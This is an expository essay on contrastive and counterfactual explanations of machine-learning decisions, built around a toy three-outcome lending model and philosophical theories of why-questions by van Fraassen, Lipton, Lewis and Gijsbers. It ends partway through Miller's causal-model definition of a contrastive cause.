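# Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning: What a Contrast Class Adds

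## A model's decision and two ways to ask about it

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are two ways to explain a single output of a machine-learning model. A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is the model's output and Q is a specific output it did not give. A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input for which the model gives a different output, as when a bank tells a customer that a higher income would have secured the loan. Both belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make model outputs understandable to the people who build the models, use them or are affected by their decisions. Researchers often treat the two as the same thing.

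In Austria, a mobile telephone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on the judgment, the customer has a right to an explanation that makes it possible to understand and challenge the decision. Providing the algorithm does not meet that standard. The Court held that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a variation in the personal data would have led to a different result. This is effectively a counterfactual explanation, but it does not specify which different result the customer has in mind.

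### A model that scores three outcomes

A model here is a function that takes in features, which are numbers describing a case, and returns a score for each possible outcome. Its decision is the outcome with the highest score. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs fit a large set of past cases. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) describes text classifiers that work this way. A neural network turns a text into a long list of numbers, a last layer turns that list into one score for each of K classes, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

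Suppose a lender uses a small model with three features: a, how many years the applicant has had an account; d, the applicant's debt in tens of thousands; and j, how many years the applicant has been in their present job. It can refuse the application, refer it to a loan officer, or approve it. The model is invented rather than trained, and its weights are round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to check. The applicant has had an account for three years, owes 20,000, and has been in their present job for one year, so a = 3, d = 2, and j = 1.

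| Outcome | Score | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 2a + 2d | 10 |
| Refer to an officer | 2a + 2d + j − 1.5 | 9.5 |
| Approve | 2a − d + 3 | 7 |

The model refuses. A long-standing account raises the score for refusal, which may seem odd, but only the ranking of the three scores matters.

Every possible applicant is a point in a space with one dimension for each feature, here three. The model divides that space into regions, one for each outcome. A decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet and their outcomes tie for the highest score. The boundaries in the lending model are flat because its scores are weighted sums, though in a neural network they can curve in almost any way. An applicant close to a boundary needs only a small change in some feature to cross it, and there may be more than one boundary nearby, each leading to a different outcome.

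Anyone can see the whole of a model that consists of three lines of arithmetic, but most models in use are nothing like this. Researchers therefore commonly explain an output after the fact. They leave the model as it is and explain one decision it has already made. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a long review of what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things, uses "explanation" in this sense and separates it from justification. A justification argues that a decision is good and need not describe how it was made. A lender who points out that people with large debts often default has justified a refusal, but may have told the applicant nothing about the model.

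Whoever explains a decision after the fact can choose how much of the model to reveal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, distinguish explanations of a model's internal logic, which may involve millions of interlocking variables, from explanations of how a decision depends on the input facts. They argue that the second kind can help a person understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, without seeing inside the model. The lending model is useful partly because its formulas are visible, so readers can check any explanation of its output against them.

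Feature attribution, the most common form of after-the-fact explanation, gives each input feature a share of the credit for an output. It compares the actual input with a reference input, called the baseline, and divides the difference in score among the features. For a weighted sum, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value. With a baseline of zero for all three features, the refusal score of 10 breaks up into 6 points for the age of the account, 4 for the debt and none for the job. These shares depend on the baseline. If it were a debt-free applicant whose account is also three years old, the age of the account would get no credit and the debt would get all of it. With either baseline, the explanation is neither contrastive nor counterfactual. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026), which studies image classifiers, points out that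 researchers typically compute attributions for one output class at a time, so the result answers "why P?" and not "why P rather than Q?" Here, the 6 and the 4 explain the refusal score but leave out the other two scores, 9.5 and 7, even though comparing the refusal score with them decided the application.

### Two questions about one refusal

An applicant who asks "why did the model refuse me?" may want to know why it refused the application rather than approving it, or why it refused the application rather than referring it to a person. Both questions are about the same outcome, the refusal, which philosophers call the fact. They call the alternative it is compared with the foil, which is approval in the first question and referral in the second. The fact and its foils together make up the contrast class.

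The foils make these two different questions, so their answers will differ. The first is about the three-point gap between 10 and 7, and the second is about the half-point gap between 10 and 9.5. Someone could fully understand the first gap and still not know why the second exists.

The same happens in larger models. Jacovi and colleagues use a short professional biography, labelled "dentist", of a man with 25 years of experience, an affiliation with a medical centre and a specialty in oral and maxillofacial surgery. A person would pick out different words in the text to explain why he is a dentist rather than an accountant than to explain why he is a dentist rather than a surgeon. A plain "why a dentist?" leaves each reader to assume a foil, which may not be the one the explanation addresses.

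A counterfactual explanation, unlike anything discussed so far, involves changing the applicant's data. In the form given by Wachter and colleagues, it states that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and that if those variables had had other values while everything else stayed constant, the model would have returned score p′. Their example is a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have received it on £45,000. Methods that produce such statements usually look for the changed input nearest to the real one. Wachter and colleagues also observe that a single decision has many counterfactual explanations, since there may be several desirable outcomes and several ways to reach each of them, so choosing the outcome is a separate step from choosing how to reach it.

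A contrast between outputs is part of the question and specifies what the asker wants compared, while a change of input is part of one kind of answer. "Why refused rather than approved?" can be answered without changing any input, for instance by naming something in the applicant's actual record that counts more towards refusal than towards approval. An applicant can also receive a letter explaining which changes would have brought approval, even if no one asked a why-question.

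The word "counterfactual" blurs the distinction because it fits both an approval that never happened and a debt that the applicant does not have. Miller notes that in theories of causation, the counterfactual is a situation in which the *cause* is missing, whereas some writers on contrastive explanation use the word for an *outcome* that did not occur. He keeps "counterfactual" for the first and calls the second the "foil". This is a good rule, and ignoring it causes problems beyond untidy wording once a model has three outcomes.

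### Why two outcomes hide the difference

Suppose the lender's model could only refuse or approve. Let m be the refusal score minus the approval score, so the model refuses exactly when m is above zero. A contrastive explanation then identifies what makes m positive, and a counterfactual explanation gives an input at which m is negative. Both concern the same number and the same decision boundary, m = 0. Approval is the only possible foil, so any input that the model does not refuse yields the foil. Someone who explains only such models could therefore use one term for both kinds of explanation.

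The question "why refused rather than approved?" compares only two scores, but with referral back in the model, approval must outscore both refusal and referral. An applicant with a = 3, d = 0.5 and j = 4 scores 7 for refusal, 9.5 for referral and 8.5 for approval. Approval now beats refusal by 1.5 points, which reverses the original comparison, but referral scores highest, so the file goes to an officer and the loan is not approved. If someone offered these figures to the original applicant as a changed input, they could truthfully say that the model would no longer refuse and that approval would outrank refusal, but not that the model would approve.

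*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), which defines explanations in formal logic, sets out to answer "Why π and not δ?", where π is the actual prediction and δ is another prediction that the asker wanted. But its definition leaves out δ. It defines an explanation as a minimal set of feature values such that, once they are given up, the rest of the input no longer guarantees π. The worked example does not reveal this omission because it has only two possible predictions, "reads" and "skips", so changing one feature from short to long ends "reads" and thereby yields "skips".

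*Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) gives a medical example with three possible diagnoses, disease types 0, 1 and 2. The model assigns a patient type 2, and someone wants to know why not type 0. A change in the test results that only removed the diagnosis of type 2 might produce type 1. The paper therefore combines types 1 and 2 into a single class, "not type 0", and looks for changes that take the patient out of it. Only type 0 lies outside that class, so this restores type 0 as the foil. The paper then uses the phrase "in other words" to move from "why not type 0?" to "what is the smallest change that gives type 0?" The first question is about the model's outputs and the second asks for one particular form of answer, so they differ in meaning, although they may well call for the same reply in the paper's setting.

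Usage in the field remains unsettled. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), by the same three authors as the loan example, classes their method among those that compute contrastive explanations directly. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) defines a contrastive explanation as the minimal changes that alter a model's decision, under the heading "Counterfactual explanations". It then uses the nearest training example with any different label, so it names no foil. The paper on *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying models, uses "contrastive explanation" for a similar case with a different predicted outcome, to avoid confusion with what statisticians who study causation mean by a counterfactual. That worry is reasonable, but "contrastive" is then no longer free to describe the question.

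Other papers argue for keeping the distinction. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) objects that many writers use the terms interchangeably although they are not synonyms. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) raises a similar objection and adds that a counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would achieve the foil. *A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods*, by Stepin, Alonso and colleagues (2021), distinguishes contrastive explanations, which justify why the output is not different, from counterfactual explanations, which say how it could be changed.

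### What naming the alternative might do

Suppose the lender gives the applicant the three formulas. These determine the gap between any two scores and every change of input that would alter the outcome. So if adding the foil "rather than approved" to the question contributes anything, it must be something other than a new fact about the model.

One possibility is that a contrast class helps with selection, because the foil picks out the relevant part of information that was already there. Miller gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. To explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs, without the eyes, wings or sting. That answer would not explain why it chose "beetle" instead of "fly", because a fly also has six legs. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose theory explains a contrast by a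 difference between the causes of the fact and those of the foil. Miller criticises earlier work for taking up contrastive questions without looking for the difference between the two cases. Someone given two complete explanations, one of the fact and one of the foil, still has to find that difference alone.

The foil may also give the explainer information about the person asking. Miller's later paper *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) treats "why P rather than Q?", when put to an algorithm, as a question from someone who expected Q. An applicant's expectation of a referral is information about the applicant, not the model, and the explainer could not have got it from the formulas. It can show which part of the model the applicant has failed to understand.

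Adding "rather than Q" to a why-question may only restate the question at greater length. This seems plausible for a model with two outcomes, where "refused" already means "not approved". Bas van Fraassen, who built his theory of explanation around the contrast class, would reply that a why-question without one is incomplete. Naming the alternative might add information, select from information that is already there, or only change the wording. Which of these it does may differ between a three-line lending model and a network whose formulas nobody can read.

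## Fact, foil and contrast class: how "rather than" changes a why-question

Philosophers who think that a why-question is incomplete without a contrast class argue mostly from examples. In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) considers the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Someone asking it may want to know why Adam rather than someone else ate the apple, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to why he ate the apple rather than handing it back, but a poor answer to why he chose it over another fruit.

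Alan Garfinkel, in *Forms of Explanation* (1981), has a similar example about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed anything at all rather than living honestly. Sutton's answer took the robbing for granted and explained only why he robbed banks rather than other places.

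Everyone in the debate accepts that Sutton and the priest misunderstood each other, but they disagree about why. Perhaps the words "why do you rob banks?" express two different questions, and Sutton answered the wrong one. Or perhaps they express one question, to which Sutton gave a true answer that did not interest the priest.

### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

Van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, so he bases his theory of explanation on a theory of such questions. He identifies a why-question with a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the topic, the statement whose truth the asker wants explained, and corresponds to the fact. X is the contrast class, a set of statements that includes P. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of thing counts as a reason. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want the mechanism, in which case the pumping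 of the heart is relevant, or the function, in which case the tissues' need for oxygen is relevant. Context usually supplies X and R without anyone stating them.

A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A bears the relation R to P and X. It is true exactly when P is true, every other member of X is false, and A is true. The word "because" signals only that A is the sort of reason the asker wanted. It does not imply that A caused P, or that P would have failed without A. Van Fraassen's example is getting out of bed at seven. If asked what led up to it, he can say that he got up because the milkman's clatter woke him. If asked for his motive, he would say that he had no real reason, and he would not cite the clatter after "because".

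Anyone who asks a why-question therefore assumes that the topic is true, that nothing else in the contrast class is true, and that at least one relevant statement is true. If Peter and Paul are both ill, it makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul is ill. Van Fraassen says that a question "arises" when people's shared background beliefs imply that the topic is the only true member of the contrast class and do not rule out every relevant answer. It can arise even if nobody knows the answer. People can reasonably reject a question that does not arise. For example, van Fraassen thinks that one can explain why a uranium atom decayed, but not why it decayed at that moment.

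The case he most wants to solve concerns paresis, a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and that few of them get. Kitcher credits the case to Michael Scriven, who used it against philosophers who thought that explaining an event meant deriving it from general laws. Syphilis seems to explain a man's paresis, although nobody could have predicted the paresis from the syphilis. In van Fraassen's version, a mother asks why her eldest son, the mayor, has the disease. If she is comparing him with her other sons, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if the question comes up just after someone has remarked that every member of the mayor's country club has a history of untreated syphilis, it has no answer, because the speakers are now comparing him with the other members.

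To judge how good a relevant answer A is, van Fraassen also asks how probable A is, whether it favours the topic P over the rest of the contrast class X, and how it compares with other available answers. Favouring is the part that uses the contrast class, and an answer can favour P without making P likely. In his example there are a thousand alternatives. At the start, ten of them, including P, have a probability of 0.099 each, and the other 990 share what is left. After the answer, P has a probability of 0.090 and every other alternative about 0.001. The answer makes P slightly less probable, but P was previously only as probable as nine of the other alternatives and is now nearly a hundred times as probable as any of them.

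Van Fraassen compares probabilities before and after the answer because a simpler test fails. Bengt Hansson, whose unpublished 1974 work he credits with the point about contrasts, had proposed that A is a good answer if, given A, the fact P is more probable than the average member of the contrast class X. But people who take vitamin C for a cold almost always recover. By Hansson's test, the vitamin explains why they recovered rather than stayed ill, even if it has no effect on colds. So a contrast class does not determine which facts are relevant.

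In van Fraassen's theory that job falls to R, and his definition puts no limit on what R may be. Salmon and Kitcher (1997), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object that any true statement could then count as an explanation. Suppose the topic is a lender's refusal, the contrast class is refusal and approval, and R holds only between the true statement that Vienna lies on the Danube and this topic and class. "The lender refused, rather than approving, because Vienna lies on the Danube" is then a true direct answer. The test of favouring should reject it, since Vienna's location does not make a refusal more likely. But van Fraassen applies that test against a selected part of the background beliefs, and admits that he can say little about how to select it. Someone could include the true statement that either Vienna does not lie on the Danube or the lender refused and did not approve. That statement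 does not imply the refusal by itself, but it does when combined with the fact that Vienna lies on the Danube, so the answer gets the highest marks.

Earlier in the same chapter, van Fraassen says that a factor can be relevant to an explanation only if it is scientifically relevant, and that context then determines which of the qualifying factors count. This would exclude the Danube, and Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, argues that Salmon and Kitcher misunderstand the role of context in the theory. However, someone must then say what makes a factor scientifically relevant, which is the old problem that context was supposed to remove. Salmon and Kitcher present van Fraassen with this choice between leaving relevance unrestricted and explaining what restricts it. Their objection applies to R but not to X, so a philosopher can hold, as Lipton does, that a why-question needs a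 contrast class and also that what counts as a reason depends on the facts about causes.

### Whether "P rather than Q" is more than "P and not Q"

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that the contrast makes no difference to what people explain. As Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, and Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, present the view, which John Carroll later defended in a similar form, the reasoning is roughly this:

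1. "P rather than Q" says no more than that P is true and Q is false.
2. So to explain why P rather than Q is to explain why P and not Q.
3. To explain why P and not Q is to explain P and to explain not-Q.
4. If P and Q exclude each other, explaining P is enough, because P's occurrence already rules out Q.

If this is right, a contrastive explanation is one or two ordinary explanations.

Step 4 is the easiest to attack. Suppose Johnson beats Christie and Williams in a race at high altitude, where he and Williams run especially well but Christie does not. Lipton points out that the altitude may then explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams. Step 4 implies that whatever explains Johnson's victory should explain both, because his victory excludes theirs.

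Steps 2 and 3 together imply that explaining why P rather than Q requires explaining P. Gijsbers quotes a counterexample from Lipton's book *Inference to the Best Explanation*. Lipton saw the play *Jumpers* on an evening when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went out. Carroll replies that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers answers with a theatregoer who hates contemporary plays and loathes older ones even more. This person also prefers contemporary plays to older ones, but it would be bizarre to give that preference as the reason for being in a theatre at all.

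Gijsbers seems to win this exchange, but a defender of Temple can still revise the theory. When someone asks why Lipton saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, the answer may assume that he saw one or the other. So perhaps explaining why P rather than Q is just explaining why P, given that either P or Q. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, attributes this version to Christopher Hitchcock and considers it the most promising of the reductions. Gijsbers has two objections to adding permission to assume "P or Q" to Temple's theory. First, ordinary why-questions don't grant such permission, so the reduction still leaves contrastive questions with something special. Second, once one may assume "P or Q", an explanation of P is automatically an explanation of not-Q, so there is no second explanation to add.

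Lipton also claims that a contrast can be harder to explain than the fact alone. Kate's good essay may explain why she won a prize, but it explains why she won rather than Frank only if it was better than his. Gijsbers replies that if Frank may have written a good essay too, then "she wrote a good essay" does not explain why Kate won either. Shan similarly claims that Donald Trump's majority of the electoral votes in 2016 explains why he became president, but not why he rather than Hillary Clinton did. Yet a majority for one candidate entails that the other did not have one, so Temple could fairly say that it explains both or neither. Both examples support the argument against reduction less well than the plays do.

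David-Hillel Ruben proposed a different reduction in 1987. On his view, to explain why P rather than Q is to explain why P occurred and why its occurrence "eclipsed" Q, or roughly, prevented it. This account fits a race with one winner, but not a case where Smith has paresis and Jones does not. Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from getting ill, so there is no eclipse to explain, yet people can ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill and get an answer.

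### Lewis's proposal and the Difference Condition

If a contrastive explanation is more than a pair of ordinary ones, some rule must determine which of P's causes belong in it. In 1986 David Lewis proposed that we explain why P rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. His example was why he visited Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash was a cause of his going there and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so it explains the contrast. He also wanted to visit a place where he had good friends, but he had good friends in Oxford too. That wish would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so it does not explain the choice.

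This rule gives sensible results for the lending model. Debt raises the scores for refusal and referral by the same amount, and it lowers the score for approval. The debt would have helped to cause a referral if the model had referred the application, but an approval would have happened despite the debt. So the debt can explain why the model refused the application rather than approving it, but not why the model refused it rather than referring it.

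Lipton finds the rule too lax. Suppose Smith has paresis, Jones does not, and both had untreated syphilis. Smith's syphilis cannot explain why he rather than Jones has paresis. But it satisfies Lewis's rule, because it was a cause of Smith's paresis and would not have been a cause of Jones's, for the trivial reason that it was Smith's. P and Q are compatible in this example, but the rule is also too lax when they are incompatible. If Oxford had invited Lewis as well, the invitation from Monash would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. It would still satisfy the rule, because Oxford's invitation, not Monash's, would have been a cause of his going to Oxford.

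Stating the rule in terms of kinds of cause instead of particular causes does not repair it. Two invitations then cancel out, as they should, but the rule also excludes Lewis's original explanation if he only goes where he is invited. In that case, an invitation would have been among the causes of a visit to Oxford, even in the original story, where Oxford sent none.

Lipton instead looks for a difference that actually exists. He takes the idea from John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it does not, and looks for a possible cause present only in the first. Lipton's Difference Condition, as quoted in Khalifa's *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, requires a cause of P together with "the absence of a corresponding event in the case of not-Q". Smith's syphilis therefore explains why he rather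 than Jones has paresis if Jones did not have syphilis, but not if he did. The condition does not require the cause to have made P probable, so it does not matter that most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis.

The table applies both rules to Lipton's cases. The results for the thermometer under Lewis's rule follow from its wording.

| Contrast | Cause offered | Does it seem to explain the contrast? | Lewis's rule | Difference Condition |
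|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith rather than Jones has paresis; only Smith had syphilis | Smith's syphilis | Yes | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| The same; both had syphilis | Smith's syphilis | No | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Lewis went to Monash rather than Oxford; only Monash invited him | Monash's invitation | Yes | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| The same; both invited him | Monash's invitation | No | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
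| The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell | Rise in temperature | Yes | Satisfied | Does not apply |
| The mercury rose rather than breaking the glass | Rise in temperature | No | Not satisfied | Does not apply |

Lipton himself raises the thermometer as a problem for his Difference Condition. The condition works smoothly when there are two actual cases to compare, but here there is only one thermometer, and no second case that lacks a rise in temperature. The same difficulty affects a particle that a field deflects from a straight path. Lewis's rule has faults, but it handles such examples. This is a problem for applying the Difference Condition to a classifier, because one decision about one applicant looks much more like the thermometer than like Smith and Jones. Miller's version for causal models has to supply the missing second case.

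"Corresponding event" is also vague. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that does not help explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. In practice people can usually tell which absence matters, although Lipton admits that he has no principled account of it. Nor does he say what to do when there are several causal differences, some favouring the fact and others the foil.

According to Khalifa, Eric Barnes adds a restriction to the causal account: "P rather than Q" can be explained only if P and Q are possible outcomes of a single type of causal process. The Difference Condition seems to need a restriction like this. Smith's syphilis caused his paresis, and nothing corresponding to it happened to the River Thames, so the condition alone would allow the absurd

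 claim that the syphilis explains why Smith fell ill rather than the Thames flooding.

Some contrasts have no causal explanation. Khalifa borrows an example from Lipton in which someone throws sticks into the air, spinning, and freezes the scene as they fall. More of the sticks are near the horizontal than near the vertical. A stick can be horizontal while pointing in any direction around a circle, but it can be vertical in only two ways. This geometric fact explains why there are more horizontal sticks rather than equal numbers of each. The Difference Condition is therefore at best a rule for causal contrasts.

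### The same case and another case

Gijsbers argues that philosophers have confused two uses of "rather than". One compares the ways a single case could have gone, such as the mercury in a thermometer rising or falling. He reserves "contrast class" for these possible outcomes, only one of which can come true. The other use compares one case with another that went differently, such as Smith with Jones, and he calls this a contrast of parallels. The two cases must have the same set of possible outcomes but different actual outcomes, and the same generalisation must explain both.

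On this analysis, "Why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis?" is short for two questions: why Smith got paresis rather than staying free of it, and why Jones stayed free of it rather than getting it. An answer applies the generalisation about syphilis twice, but answering "Why did Jones rather than Smith win first prize?" takes only one application of the rule that the best essay wins. If Gijsbers is right, Temple and Carroll correctly described parallels but wrongly took their account to cover every contrast. Carroll's favourite examples split into two explanations, unlike the example of *Jumpers* and *Candide*.

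Most people with syphilis never develop paresis, so one might think that syphilis does not explain why Smith developed paresis, but does explain why he rather than Jones did, since Jones could not have. The contrast would then be easier to explain than one of its halves. Gijsbers thinks that syphilis explains Smith's paresis perfectly well. For anyone who disagrees, he offers a weaker requirement, that an explanation of the contrast must explain one half and leave it possible for someone to explain the other.

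Lipton interprets the same question differently. He thinks that people who ask about Smith and Jones are often interested in Smith alone, and want to know what would have been different in Smith's past if he had not had paresis. Nobody can observe that, so Jones stands in for the healthy Smith, much as the control in an experiment stands in for the treated subject without the treatment. Lipton therefore finds only one explanation, about Smith, rather than the two that Gijsbers finds.

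They also disagree about what "rather than" implies. Lipton says that he would not withdraw the question of why Jane rather than Frank won the philosophy prize if he learned that the committee sometimes awards two prizes. Gijsbers thinks that such a question invites people to assume that the two outcomes could not both happen. If Adam had meant to eat both the apple and the pear, a correct answer to "why the apple rather than the pear?" would begin by rejecting that assumption.

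Two kinds of contrastive question are easy to tell apart for a machine-learning model, even if the English wording is disputed. An applicant may ask why the model refused her rather than approving her, which compares two possible outputs for one input. She may instead ask why it refused her when it approved her neighbour, which compares two real inputs. Miller defines the two separately.

A contrast can also appear in the answer. Gijsbers's 2012 book chapter *Contrastive Explanation* describes Susan, who robbed a sports shop. It may be true that the police arrested her because she stole the bicycle rather than buying it, but false that they arrested her because she stole the bicycle rather than the skis. Gijsbers argues that every explanation has this double form: P rather than Q, because C rather than D. He uses it to explain what is wrong with a well-known bad explanation, that salt dissolves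 because someone has cast a dissolving spell on it. The answer suggests a contrast with salt that has no spell on it, but that salt dissolves too. If a sorcerer's apprentice thinks he has put silicon dioxide in the water, however, "because it is hexed salt" is a good answer, since salt dissolves and silicon dioxide does not. The choice of D therefore affects whether an explanation is correct, just as the choice of Q does. In the lending model, Q is another decision and D is another value of some feature, so even someone who has named a foil may still have to say which debt the applicant's actual debt is being compared with.

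### Whether every explanation is contrastive

Contrastivists hold that every explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", even if nobody mentions Q. Shan lists van Fraassen, Garfinkel, Khalifa and George Botterill as contrastivists, and Temple, Ruben, Carroll and Michael Strevens as opponents. The contrastivists' main argument is the one from the example of Adam and the apple. "Why did this sample of copper burn green?" could mean "why green rather than yellow?", "why did it burn green rather than not burning?" or "why this sample rather than the others?" These questions need different answers, so no answer is satisfactory until someone specifies the contrast. Botterill adds that an inquiry without an explicit contrast still has an implicit one.

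Khalifa tries to explain why contrasts would be so common by comparing a request for an explanation to a reproach. On his account, someone asks why P rather than Q when they think that another person has accepted "P and not Q" without being entitled to it, typically because something in dispute would have led one to expect Q. Copernicus's critics thought that if the Earth moved, the stars should show parallax, a shift in apparent position as the observer moves. They saw no shift, so they demanded to know why the stars were fixed rather than in parallax. Copernicus replied that the stars were much further away than people had supposed. The account describes sceptical questioners well, but it less obviously describes a child who asks why the sky is blue and had no expectation that it would be any other colour. Khalifa's official claim is only that it is fruitful to regard what people explain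 as having the form "P rather than Q".

These examples show that people often have a foil in mind, but not that they must. Paul Markwick, following Paul Humphreys, says that someone might want to know why the copper burned green without wondering why it was green rather than red. Contrastivists usually respond that this person wants to know why the flame was green rather than not green. Gijsbers defended this response in 2011, arguing that any question "why P?" can take this form without changing its meaning, and that a single account of all explanations is worth having. In a later paper that Shan quotes, Gijsbers calls the same response ad hoc, a move philosophers make only to save the theory.

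Strevens thinks the move defeats contrastivism altogether. Shan sets out his argument like this:

1. All scientific explanations are contrastive.
2. If so, an explanation of P that names no contrast is really an explanation of why P rather than not-P.
3. Explaining why P rather than not-P requires explaining why not-P did not occur.
4. Explaining P does not require explaining why not-P did not occur.
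5. So the reinterpretation in step 2 is wrong, and not all explanations are contrastive.

The argument is not very persuasive in this form. Saying that not-P did not occur is the same as saying that P occurred, so steps 3 and 4 can both be true only if explaining a fact is different from explaining its double negation. Shan objects to step 2 instead. A contrastivist can say that the hidden foil is a particular alternative, such as a yellow flame, rather than not-P. The dispute then depends on whether anyone can explain why the flame was green without also explaining why it was not some other colour, which Markwick and the contrastivists already disagreed about.

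Shan concludes that neither side has proved its case. To prove that all explanation is non-contrastive, one must reduce contrastive explanations to ordinary ones and also show that the ordinary ones are more basic. Contrastivists must show the reverse. Otherwise each kind may be reducible to the other, and the choice between them is a matter of convention. Shan also discusses Gijsbers's later attempt to reconcile the two sides, in which a contrastive explanation is part of a full explanation of P, and the full explanation covers every possible contrast. But Gijsbers admits that nobody gives a full explanation in this sense, and Shan doubts that the distinction is worth keeping if one of the two kinds never occurs.

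### What each side must say a contrast class adds

On Temple's account, naming Q adds one more fact to explain, which is that Q did not happen. But if a model can give only one decision at a time, refusing an application already implies not approving it, so "rather than approve" would be redundant. The altitude race and the two plays are good reasons to think it is not redundant, so a reductionist does better to adopt Hitchcock's version, in which the foil lets whoever answers assume that either P or Q happened.

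How much this helps depends on the foil. According to Gijsbers, "why P rather than Q?" is no harder to answer than "why P′ rather than Q′?" if P′ implies P and Q implies Q′. A more specific foil makes a question easier, and a more specific fact makes it harder. For example, explaining why the lending model refused rather than approved is at least as easy as explaining why it refused rather than did not refuse, because the second explanation must also deal with referral. When the foil is simply not-P, the assumption is "P or not-P", which is trivially true. A contrastivist who reads every plain why-question as "why P rather than not-P?" must therefore concede that the contrast class adds nothing useful in those cases.

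On van Fraassen's theory, X is part of what makes something a question and adds no information about the world. Without a question, there is nothing to explain. He rejects the suggestion that an omniscient being would have the complete explanation of an event, while people grasp only the fragments that match their interests. If such a being had no particular interests, no why-questions would arise for it, so it would have all the information but no explanations. If it did have interests, its questions would depend on context as much as anyone's.

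For Lipton, the foil makes an indeterminate question determinate. Asking what made the difference between P and not-P means asking how the past would have differed if P had not happened, and usually that has no definite answer. Johnson could have lost the race in countless ways, but if the question is why he won rather than Christie, only the ways in which Christie wins matter. A foil from another case also holds part of the past constant. Suppose someone asks why India had a famine when other countries with a drought did not. The drought is common to both sides, so it stays fixed, and the answer must be something else, perhaps India's lack of food reserves. If the comparison is with other years in India when reserves were just as low, the lack of reserves stays fixed and the drought is the answer. Lipton notices that by comparing Smith with Jones, the asker can hold fixed everything the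 two have in common, including similarities the asker does not know about.

This is why he thinks a contrastive explanation can be more useful than a complete one. Suppose a car is belching black smoke, and its owner has a full derivation of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the engine. Many of the causes in the derivation also cause the car to run normally, and removing one of them might only stop the engine. The derivation does not show which premises would have been false if the car had not been smoking. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally leaves out what the two conditions share, so it is far more likely to lead the owner to the fault.

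## Exact definitions of contrast in causal models and in logic

Lipton's Difference Condition requires two cases to compare, but the owner of the smoking car has only one. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller constructs the other case with a kind of causal model that gives "what would have happened" an exact meaning. Other researchers define contrast in formal logic, using only a classifier's mapping from inputs to outputs. The two approaches differ on whether an explanation of P rather than Q must mention a cause of P.

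### Structural equations and actual causes

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Factors outside the model fix some of the variables, and an equation computes each of the others. Intervening on a variable means deleting its equation, setting it to a chosen value, and recomputing everything that depends on it. In the lending model, for example, setting the debt to 5,000 and leaving the other two features alone changes the decision to an approval.

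Miller returns to the program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. The program uses the following table and outputs "unknown" for any other combination of features.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

The number of legs helps cause the label that the program gives an animal, and that label is what needs explaining. In nature, having eight legs does not make an animal a spider, because its genes are responsible for both.

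Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined what it is for one event in such a model to be an actual cause of another. Miller uses a simpler version that Halpern published in 2015. The fact that some variables X have the values x is an actual cause of P if:

1. X = x and P are both true.
2. Some other setting of X would have made P false, perhaps with certain other variables held at their actual values.
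3. No smaller part of X = x meets these conditions.

A cause can therefore consist of several facts, and Miller calls any part of it a partial cause. When the program labels a picture "bee", each of the five features is an actual cause by itself, because changing any one of them would have produced "unknown", so the six legs are as good an answer to "why a bee?" as the stinger.

### Why this rather than that

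Miller defines a cause of P rather than Q as a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. It gives the actual values of some variables next to the values that would have gone with Q. The pair must meet five conditions:

1. X = x is at least a partial cause of P.
2. Q is false.
3. Interventions can produce a hypothetical situation in which X = y is at least a partial cause of Q.
4. The two halves have no event in common.
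5. X is as large as the other conditions allow.

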